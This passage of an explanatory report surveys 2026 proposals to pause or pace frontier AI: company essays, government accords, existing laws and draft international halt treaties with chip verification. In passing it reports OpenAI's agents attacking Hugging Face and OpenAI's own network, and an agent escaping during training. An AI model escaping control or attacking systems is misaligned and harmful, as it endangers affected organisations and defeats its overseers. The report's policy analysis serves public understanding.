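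Amodei's first reason applies only to a pause that authoritarian states don't join. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. If he would, the remaining problem is how to arrange and check one. If he wouldn't, his argument depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be made safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for that confidence.

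The promise to stop is also vaguer than the one Anthropic withdrew in February. The old policy tied a pause to test results and the state of the company's safeguards. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and Amodei does not say what would change their minds.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They propose "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

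The essay contains no number for any threshold and no date. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

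Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that every company uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide text into tokens. OpenAI has started to publish its own scores. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable system. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations as well, and any effective limit would have to depend heavily on them.

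The measure also has no score that naturally corresponds to human ability. Language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word, but for years they remained worse at most jobs. Someone would still have to decide which score means AI is too far ahead of people.

OpenAI complains in the essay that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It cites its September pause as an example of the competitive disadvantage this can create, and wants shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. This is again the prisoner's dilemma, and publishing the perplexity scores is a small step towards letting rivals check. Business Standard notes that nobody has yet agreed on how far AI may exceed human abilities before restrictions apply, or on how to tell whether a model can safely help train its successor.

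### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The company decides for itself when its security and alignment work is finished. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. Five weeks later, after the shares had gone on sale, Amodei presented the delay as an example to the industry.

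The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay happened, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement to investors. But it doesn't show that the delay was longer than Anthropic would have needed anyway. Companies often miss their own schedules, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a project is running late or was deliberately postponed.

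The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work, and a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he does not commit Anthropic to publishing a record of how it uses a new model during the two weeks. Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies should not be trusted as enough on its own, and gives this as a reason for legislation.

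Anthropic's lobbying makes some critics doubt that it wants strong legislation. In October a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress became public. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the November essay very good but wants to judge Anthropic by its actions, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic could answer him simply by supporting a bill that contains Amodei's five principles.

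Others think the proposals would suit Anthropic too well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small companies most and protect established ones. Most start-ups would be exempt from the rules Amodei wants, which would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. But a company trying to catch up would have to pay for the same evaluators and observe the same waiting periods as a rival worth more than a trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic made its proposal when it was ahead of its competitors.

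### Releases during the slowdown

The companies kept releasing new models while they talked about slowing down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 but restricted Mythos to approved organisations.

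Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, replied that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". This is consistent with what Amodei wrote in September, and some companies could have slowed down training despite the releases. But if companies can release several new frontier models in three months and still be pacing, the public has no obvious way to tell whether they are.

The releases by Google and Moonshot are a bigger problem for the plan. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are so close together. He also thought American developers were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Each week that Anthropic waits alone therefore uses up part of a small lead, and neither its shareholders nor its leaders will accept that indefinitely.

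### How little time a 14-day wait adds

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates how much time the waiting period might add. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a model it can no longer stop. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. Häggström considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits and because six generations may be too many.

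The proposed law does better by the same calculation, since six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working during each wait, using the previous model. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even those waits are too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

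A waiting period has more effect as development gets faster. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time. If AI could build its own successor in two weeks, the same wait would halve the speed of development. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. Amodei's rule is therefore better suited to preventing a sudden runaway than to buying time now. At 26 generations a year, though, people would have very little time to understand each model before the next one arrived.

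Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone and tell the world why, whatever its competitors do. In the two-company example, a company that stops alone gets the worst result, so stopping alone makes commercial sense only if it persuades rivals or governments to follow. Häggström argues from moral duty instead. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome, or preferably prevent it, without asking for guarantees from anyone else.

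## How governments have responded

Each company that slowed down in 2026 had to worry about rivals that did not. A government can remove that worry by ordering every developer in its territory to stop at the same time, but none of the agreements governments announced that autumn does so. The United States did take binding action to slow China's AI development.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On September 29 he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for advanced AI, including models already on sale. An executive order issued that day tells federal agencies to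 use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump calls it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee will oversee both.

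Monitoring during training could expose a dangerous run while there is still time to stop it, but the company still decides whether to stop. The signatories promise to see that any issues are "remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but they do not promise to suspend training or delay a release until then. The companies also have no common auditor or test, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's.

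Several of the same companies had promised more in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That promise was also voluntary, and Anthropic's retreat from its own pause pledge in February 2026 suggests how easily a company can drop one. But it did cover training, and the accord includes no comparable promise.

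The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but those laws would require audits rather than limits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which seems fair.

At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he said that people have to watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some members of Congress disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party's victory in the midterm elections may get such proposals a hearing, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

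### The US–China channel and dialogue

After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

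The Chinese government describes a more modest arrangement that began earlier. On September 24 its commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had already held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade consultations in the US, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. If AI safety stays on the trade agenda, a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

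US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the talks to lead the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). InfoCom noted that when the White House announced the channel, it gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count. By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

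Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. The Chinese account of the meeting includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have not settled which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision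 to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. The new understanding is broader but much vaguer. Both concern the use of AI, so neither limits which models developers can train.

The incident channel could only pass on information that a government already had, so it could not stop a training run or delay a release either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face in July, the American government could not have warned anyone during the nine days before OpenAI noticed.

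Even so, a channel like this can be a first step. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, and two months later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both followed from the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline did not cause the treaty. But on AI, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries can achieve given their present relationship.

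### The Paris call and the Manchester Compact

In November 2026 the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The Canadian news site BetaKit reports that the companies will allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. The United States, China, Britain, Google and Meta did not sign.

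The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the White House accord. It could interrupt a training run if the system that went wrong was an agent still in training, like the one that escaped at OpenAI in September. But it applies only to a system that is already causing trouble, and the company could start training a better one the next day. The promised testing might delay a release if a developer took a bad result seriously. Nobody has explained how anyone would enforce either promise, and the governments that signed have little power over the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese.

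Britain is trying to involve more major governments. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. He told MPs that Britain would use its year in charge of the group to seek human control "at every level" of AI development.

The compact has no agreed text, so its terms are still open, although Burnham has not asked for a halt. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block a strong text. Its declarations are not legally binding, so either leader could also ignore a weaker one that was adopted. A compact that called for testing before release might delay some models if member states then passed laws to require it.

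### Which governments can already halt a model

Several governments can keep a model off the market, but hardly any have a law that lets them stop a company from training one. The table compares four laws written for AI.

| Law | Where it applies | Power over release | Power over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for models presumed risky because their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None over research and development before a model reaches the market |
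| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | The developer must publish a safety report by the time of release, but the state cannot block the model | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | None |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Regulators can require a security assessment and suspend a service | None over models that the public cannot use |

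Among democracies, the European Union has the strongest of these powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

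A company that plans to sell a model in Europe must also assess the model's risks while developing it, and notify the Commission once it knows the training will pass the compute threshold. So the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends. But an American company could withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it everywhere else and use it in-house to build the next one.

California came closer to controlling training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose information. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from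 models they use internally.

New York's legislature wanted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before the law took effect, and the final version follows California's approach.

The clearest examples of regulators stopping AI products or training come from privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. It began the training in 2025 after giving people a way to object.

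The Meta case shows that a regulator can delay training, at least on one set of data. But Meta released a much larger model, trained on other data, only a month after agreeing to the delay. In both cases the company restarted once it had dealt with the complaint, which had nothing to do with how capable the models were.

A government can also stop a developer from training a model by denying it chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. A developer that relied on those data centres might have to shrink or abandon a planned training run. Of that autumn's measures, only this one could do much to limit frontier training, and it targets foreign companies. Congress has given no agency comparable power over an American company training a model in the United States. A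 president might try to use emergency economic powers to stop such a company, but the company would almost certainly challenge the order in court.

Officials would also have to know when to act. The American government's centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI plans to spend more on compute in an average day in 2026 than the American centre gets in 13 years.

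### Why governments refuse to slow down

American officials mostly cite competition with China. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. On this view, if the United States slows down and China does not, Americans will face the same risks from AI but have worse models to protect them.

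Like Amodei's version, this argument counts against a long halt by the United States alone, but not against one that includes China, provided each country could check on the other. It also depends on whoever builds the most capable AI being able to control it. OpenAI's agents attacked a US-based company and OpenAI's own network, and winning the race would not have protected either of them.

Bessent himself described China as "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If he is right, the United States would lose little of its lead in hardware by slowing down for a few months. It could still lose much of its lead in models, which is far smaller. The size of the lead therefore limits how long the United States could safely slow down alone, but it does not rule out doing so.

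Governments also want the economic benefits of AI. Trump has vowed not to permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". The four largest data-centre companies plan capital spending in 2026 equal to more than 2% of American economic output, although some of it goes abroad. Any president who stopped this investment would risk a recession. Advocates of a pause can reply that businesses have not yet found uses for everything existing models can do, so many of the benefits would remain even if the investment stopped.

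Some officials don't believe the companies that ask for restraint. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, and critics of Amodei's later proposals share it. But companies are no longer the only ones warning of the dangers. Burnham's warning about losing control came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no products. Distrust of the leading companies would also be a better reason to appoint public inspectors than to sign an accord that lets the companies police themselves.

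### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Chinese leaders talk more readily about safety than Trump does. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

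Neither man proposed slowing down. In Ding's comparison, the driver wants good brakes in order to go faster. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November restrictions on chips, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, wants the United States to deal with such "negative factors" first. Washington would find that difficult, because the restrictions are the main thing keeping China behind. The Chinese armed forces also hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute.

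Some Chinese researchers have gone much further than their government. In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which would directly restrict recursive self-improvement if governments enforced it. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. They do not make policy, but Xi wrote to Yao a few months later to praise his work.

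The United States has never made China a serious offer of a joint halt, so it is hard to tell how the Chinese government would respond. Chinese officials lose nothing by sounding responsible while the American president rejects all limits, and their response to an offer would show whether they mean it.

### Talks take longer than models

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Leaders of rival powers rarely meet four times in a year. But in the eight weeks between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, the two governments were still working out how to warn each other of an accident, while Google, Anthropic and Moonshot released at least seven new models.

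The G20 summit in Manchester is a year away. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, models will by then handle tasks about three times as long as they do now. If the doubling time has halved, as METR's findings about Anthropic might suggest, the tasks will be about eleven times as long. Even if G20 leaders agree to everything Burnham is asking for, the text could be out of date because it describes the AI of 2026.

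Legislation can take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments act much faster when they already have the power they need. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy within about a day of the country's order.

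## Proposals for an international halt

None of the agreements that governments announced in 2026 limits the training of AI models, but researchers outside government have designed several that would. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs. A group of mostly academic researchers wants to stop the production of chips that can train new models. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, would allow supervised development until about 2035 and then pause it at the level of top human experts. All these plans need both the United States and China to take part, and each country would insist on checking the other's compliance for itself.

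### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is written as a treaty, with numbered articles and best guesses for the quantities. It limits compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Compared with GPT-4's training compute |
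|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than 1/2,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 1/2,000 to 1/20 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 1/20 |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 1/200 |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the last column uses an estimate. In its forecast for 2030, Epoch AI described 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

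Developers now get much more out of the same compute, so a limit at a twentieth of GPT-4's compute would not take AI back to before 2023. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it fell about 80-fold in the four years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. A training run at the limit today could therefore match one that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, four times GPT-4's compute. The limit was set low partly to allow for this.

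People could keep using models that already exceed the limit (there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025). The separate cap on further training would stop developers from improving those models with large reinforcement learning runs.

Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate how much compute the run would use. The code could use only methods on an approved list, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could order a pause. The body could also allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

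A halt would work only if governments knew where the chips were. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them and register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

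The number 16 follows from the compute limits. Running at full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take them 40 years.

Inspectors could compare the register with the chips installed and check whether they were training a model or running one. Outside the declared sites, governments would rely on sales records, electricity use, satellite images, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are already. Smaller ones would be harder to find, and the draft leaves much of that search to each country's police and intelligence services, with international oversight.

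The draft also prohibits research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. The authors say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think a cap on compute alone would eventually fail, once even home computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design used in nearly all language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

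Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. An unfamiliar method in the code of an approved training run would also suggest that somebody had done forbidden work. This is still the weakest part of the scheme, because researchers can have ideas anywhere, without the building and power supply a data centre needs, and watching people is more intrusive than counting chips.

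The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. States that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as concern grows.

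### Building the off switch first

The machinery for a halt would take years to build, so a government that started only once it wanted a halt might be too late. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research therefore recommends building the "off switch" now, before anyone agrees to use it. A warning shot might then lead to a short pause, which would give governments time to negotiate a longer one. If the United States were confident that other countries' AI was not yet dangerous, it could also pause alone and use that as leverage for a global pause.

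This fits Kingdon's finding that policy windows soon close. It also lets people who disagree about the risk of extinction work together, since chip registers and inspections would help against terrorism too. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. The details are harder to accept, because the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or at least prepare to, while its companies were still racing to develop AI. A mechanism for halting only American companies would be much simpler to build, but using it would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

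### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, for perhaps ten years. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus, a science magazine.

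The proposal relies on a difference in what the hardware has to do. To run a language model, a chip turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights don't change during this process.

Training starts with the same calculation, known as the forward pass. Backpropagation, or the backward pass, then finds how much the error *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*. Finally, the computer changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

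*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning also has to calculate gradients and change the weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also needs much more memory, because the chips must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass and usually several extra numbers for each weight. Training a large model also requires fast connections between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one system. The same article notes that when a model writes text, the speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read the weights from memory.

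An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Holliday says designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests. The most extreme version has one model's weights built permanently into the circuits. The start-up Taalas already makes such chips, and according to AI Central it has to alter only two of about 100 metal layers for each new model. Taalas claims it can ship cards about two months after receiving a new model's weights.

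A chip like that is a poor investment while better models keep appearing. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers point out that a pause would make it a better investment, because the model inside would stay current for years. A pause would therefore create a market for the hardware used to enforce it.

Millions of chips that can train AI models are already in use, and nobody could replace them all at once. Governments would first have to register nearly all of them and verify that they were not being used for training. As inference-only chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them in a new race later. Some might be kept in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for declared research.

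Anyone trying to evade a halt would have trouble getting new chips. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines' mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Existing chips can be traced through tax records, because a company that hid $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

Using the chips secretly would also be hard. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A violator would have to keep that many chips busy while pretending they were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

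Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, but this may be too confident. Epoch AI's highest estimate for smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, was close to its middle estimate for everything OpenAI was using, and China also has domestic chips and chips it bought legally. But a secret project would need to divert a large part of China's chips, and people would probably notice.

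### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario subtitled "Plan A". The group is best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence leads to disaster. The group presents the new scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, government action delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

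According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Until 2035, companies in several countries would keep building better models, but slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios' *First look* that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

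*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that only 8% of Americans would be doing paid work by the mid-2030s under its plan, so few people living through it would call it a slowdown. The plan accepts enormous disruption from human-level AI and tries to prevent a sudden jump beyond it.

Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Open research would give outsiders another way to notice cheating. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. If AI researchers normally published everything, a team that stopped publishing would attract attention.

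The same openness would help countries outside the deal catch up. MIRI's draft would prohibit research into better algorithms, while the AI Futures Project would have companies share it. The AI Futures Project's approach therefore depends even more on controlling chips.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says that governments would track 98.5% of chips and that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop. Whether 98.5% is enough depends on the total number of chips. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, about as many as a frontier training run needs. A secret project would struggle to overtake the legal projects while they are still advancing with 65 times as much hardware, but the untracked chips would matter much more once the legal projects stop in 2035. MIRI similarly argues that the danger comes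 from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

The summary also mentions an assumption that it will take anyone ten years to assemble enough untrackable compute. If the ten years start with the deal in 2029, they end in 2039, before the pause ends.

A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, welcomes the plan's transparency but calls the plan only half a deal. It says the plan gives plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because somebody would have to judge in 2035 that AI had reached the agreed level, and in 2040 that it was safe to continue.

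The AI Futures Project has also suggested measures that the United States could take by itself. The simplest measure in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute to run models for customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap.

### How well governments could check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons for basing verification on compute: frontier AI depends on compute, and the large sites that provide it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Inspectors then have to determine whether owners are using their declared chips as they say and whether any chips are undeclared.

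Governments could begin some verification with existing tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location would make some of those visits unnecessary, but the technology is at an early stage.

Checking what the chips are doing without learning a company's secrets is harder. One approach is for inspectors to take a sample of the answers that a data centre's operator claims it produced, run the same model on the same questions and see whether the answers match. The work of producing all the reported answers should also account for the time the chips were busy. If it accounts for only half, the inspectors would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

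These methods are still immature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for use between rival states, is a draft that invites engineers to find its mistakes. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could demand to see everything the chips were running or, as Barnett suggests as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would be convincing but would also end the income from existing models. A strict halt may therefore already be verifiable, but only through measures that few governments would accept. Better technology is meant to make verification more acceptable to them.

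States have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But AI facilities, unlike missile sites, are commercial, and inspectors could steal trade secrets worth billions.

Inspections also have to find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time the other side would have. In his example, China or another follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and he assumes their compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could close the same gap. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

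When countries have less time to respond, they need better, more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, the deal stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a 60-month pause.

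Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and the exact dates mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer the hardwired pause. If the stock of training-capable chips shrank each year, the time available to respond could grow instead, at least until better algorithms offset the loss of chips.

### The case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for restraint in a series of essays on AI alignment. He says that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity could lose control if developers build the next generation too soon. AI systems may do most of the safety research, but they will need time too. Carlsmith thinks that opponents of restraint who accept this danger are in effect planning to die in any scenario where survival requires slowing down.

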